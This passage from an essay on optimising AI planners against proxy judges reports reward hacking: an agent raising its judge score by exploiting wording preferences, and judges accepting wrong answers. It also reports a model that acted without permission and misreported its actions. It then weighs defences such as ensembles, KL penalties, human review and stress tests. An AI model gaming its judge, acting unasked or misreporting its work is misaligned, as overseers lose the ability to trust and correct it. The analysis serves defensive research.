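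Other recent work also reports scores rising without a matching improvement in quality. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied models that score each step of a piece of reasoning, and found that scores became near-perfect while accuracy stagnated. Part of the gain in score was due to style. In an experiment described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic process for improving an AI agent raised the agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by exploiting the judge's preferences about wording. Nobody looking only at the scores could have told this from real progress. Research cited in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that judges also favour text like their own, which could be a particular problem when a model judges plans written by a closely related model.

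An LLM judge may be a poor target even before anyone trains against it. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 requests. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But much of that correlation came from agreement about which requests had better answers, which doesn't help a system choose among answers to the same request. Within a request, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

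If errors are normal, the expected share of the possible gain equals r, or 27%, which is close to this figure. Tied scores probably explain some of the difference, because GPT-5 gave two answers the same score about two thirds of the time. As with the moral-judgment studies, a correlation across very different cases overstates how well a model can tell similar ones apart, and a planner's best candidates are likely to be similar.

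### Ways to protect a proxy

The simplest protection is to optimise less. In Gao's curves, the true value rises before it falls, and accepting schemes that score 3 or more works reasonably well in the heavy-tailed example above. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy's score keeps rising after the true value has peaked.

Developers often penalise a system for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping the optimisation early and brought no further benefit. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can't guarantee safety if scores are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose scores above x originally occur with probability 1/x³, and a system makes scores above 1,000 happen 0.5% of the time. This adds at least 5 to its average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.07, less than half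 that produced by choosing the better of two answers. The proof shows that such behaviour is possible even under a tight limit on KL divergence, but training may not find it.

**Ensembles** combine several proxies in the hope that their mistakes differ. If one proxy's errors vary as much as the true values, averaging four such proxies with independent errors raises the correlation with the true values from 0.71 to 0.89, and the value of the candidate they score highest out of 1,000 from 2.30 to 2.90. If the proxies share half of their error variance, that value rises only to 2.54, and an unlimited number of proxies would raise it only to 2.65. Language models trained on much of the same text probably do share many errors. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, reduced the damage. In the title of one of these studies, Eisenstein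 and colleagues (2023) state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Pessimistic scoring needs an estimate of how uncertain the proxy is. In Landesberg's tests, GPT-5's stated probability that one answer was better than another had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities it assigned to its output tokens. Stated probabilities are useful for ordinary answers, but optimising against a judge also selects for answers that the judge is confidently wrong about. Wang had calibrated every judge on answers the models gave before training, yet one judge later gave a score of 0.82 to a fluent solution whose final sum was wrong.

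Stronger judges help. In Wang's experiments, the larger judge within a family was always fooled less, and judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less too. But size is an unreliable guide across families, as three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, eventually accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller model's wrong answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that evaluators that reason better are not necessarily more robust.

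Developers can improve a judge without making it larger by changing the question they ask it. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly instead of scoring each separately, it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21%. Some of the pairs were deliberately easy, and the advantage was less dependable when GPT-5 had to choose among four answers. Rewriting a judge's instructions seems less effective. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of rewriting and concludes that a judge may ignore its instructions.

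Asking people is probably the most valuable protection while they can still assess the plans. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.71 and normal errors, and someone correctly picks the best of the ten plans it scores highest out of 1,000. Those ten human judgments raise the expected value from 2.30 to about 3.0, close to the 3.24 of a perfect proxy. With heavy-tailed errors, all ten plans may be mistakes, but the person can at least reject them.

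Developers can also use people's answers to retrain the proxy as the system changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

β d log k

to the gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* likewise reports that frequent audits curb the share of reward that real quality doesn't justify.

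Neither approach helps with plans whose faults people can't see, which was Gao's concern in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*. The system also has to ask people before it goes ahead with a plan, and it may not do so even if it understands their wishes. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing the model. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks in these tests without asking permission and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

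### Testing a proxy at a given strength

A proxy that is safe for choosing among ten plans can be unsafe for choosing among ten million, so a test has to specify how strong the optimisation will be. The test also needs evidence of quality that is independent of the score, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls for. For the woodland, the experimenters could use a detailed simulation of how woods grow, keep its results from both the proxy and the planner, and check part of the simulation against surveys of real woods.

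The planner would then choose the scheme the proxy rated highest from 10 schemes, from 100, and so on, up to at least a hundred times as many as it would consider in real use. The experimenters would record the chosen scheme's true value at each level. They would also run the planner on the true values, as Wang did, to learn how much improvement was possible. If true value was still rising at the highest level, the proxy would have some margin of safety. If it had levelled off or begun to fall, the planner should stop well short of the level where that happened.

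Rare disasters can go unnoticed in an average, so the experimenters would need many independent runs at the intended strength. If 3,000 runs produce no disaster, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take about three million runs, which only a simulation could provide.

Wahi points out that reward hacking can arise when a system changes its weights, selects among outputs or revises its prompts, and that a defence against one of these may not work against another. The experimenters should therefore repeat the test with each method the real system will use, and with a team that deliberately looks for bad schemes the proxy rates highly. A pass would apply only to those methods, that strength of optimisation and that kind of decision. A more capable planner would need a new test, because it could find schemes that the earlier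 planner never found.
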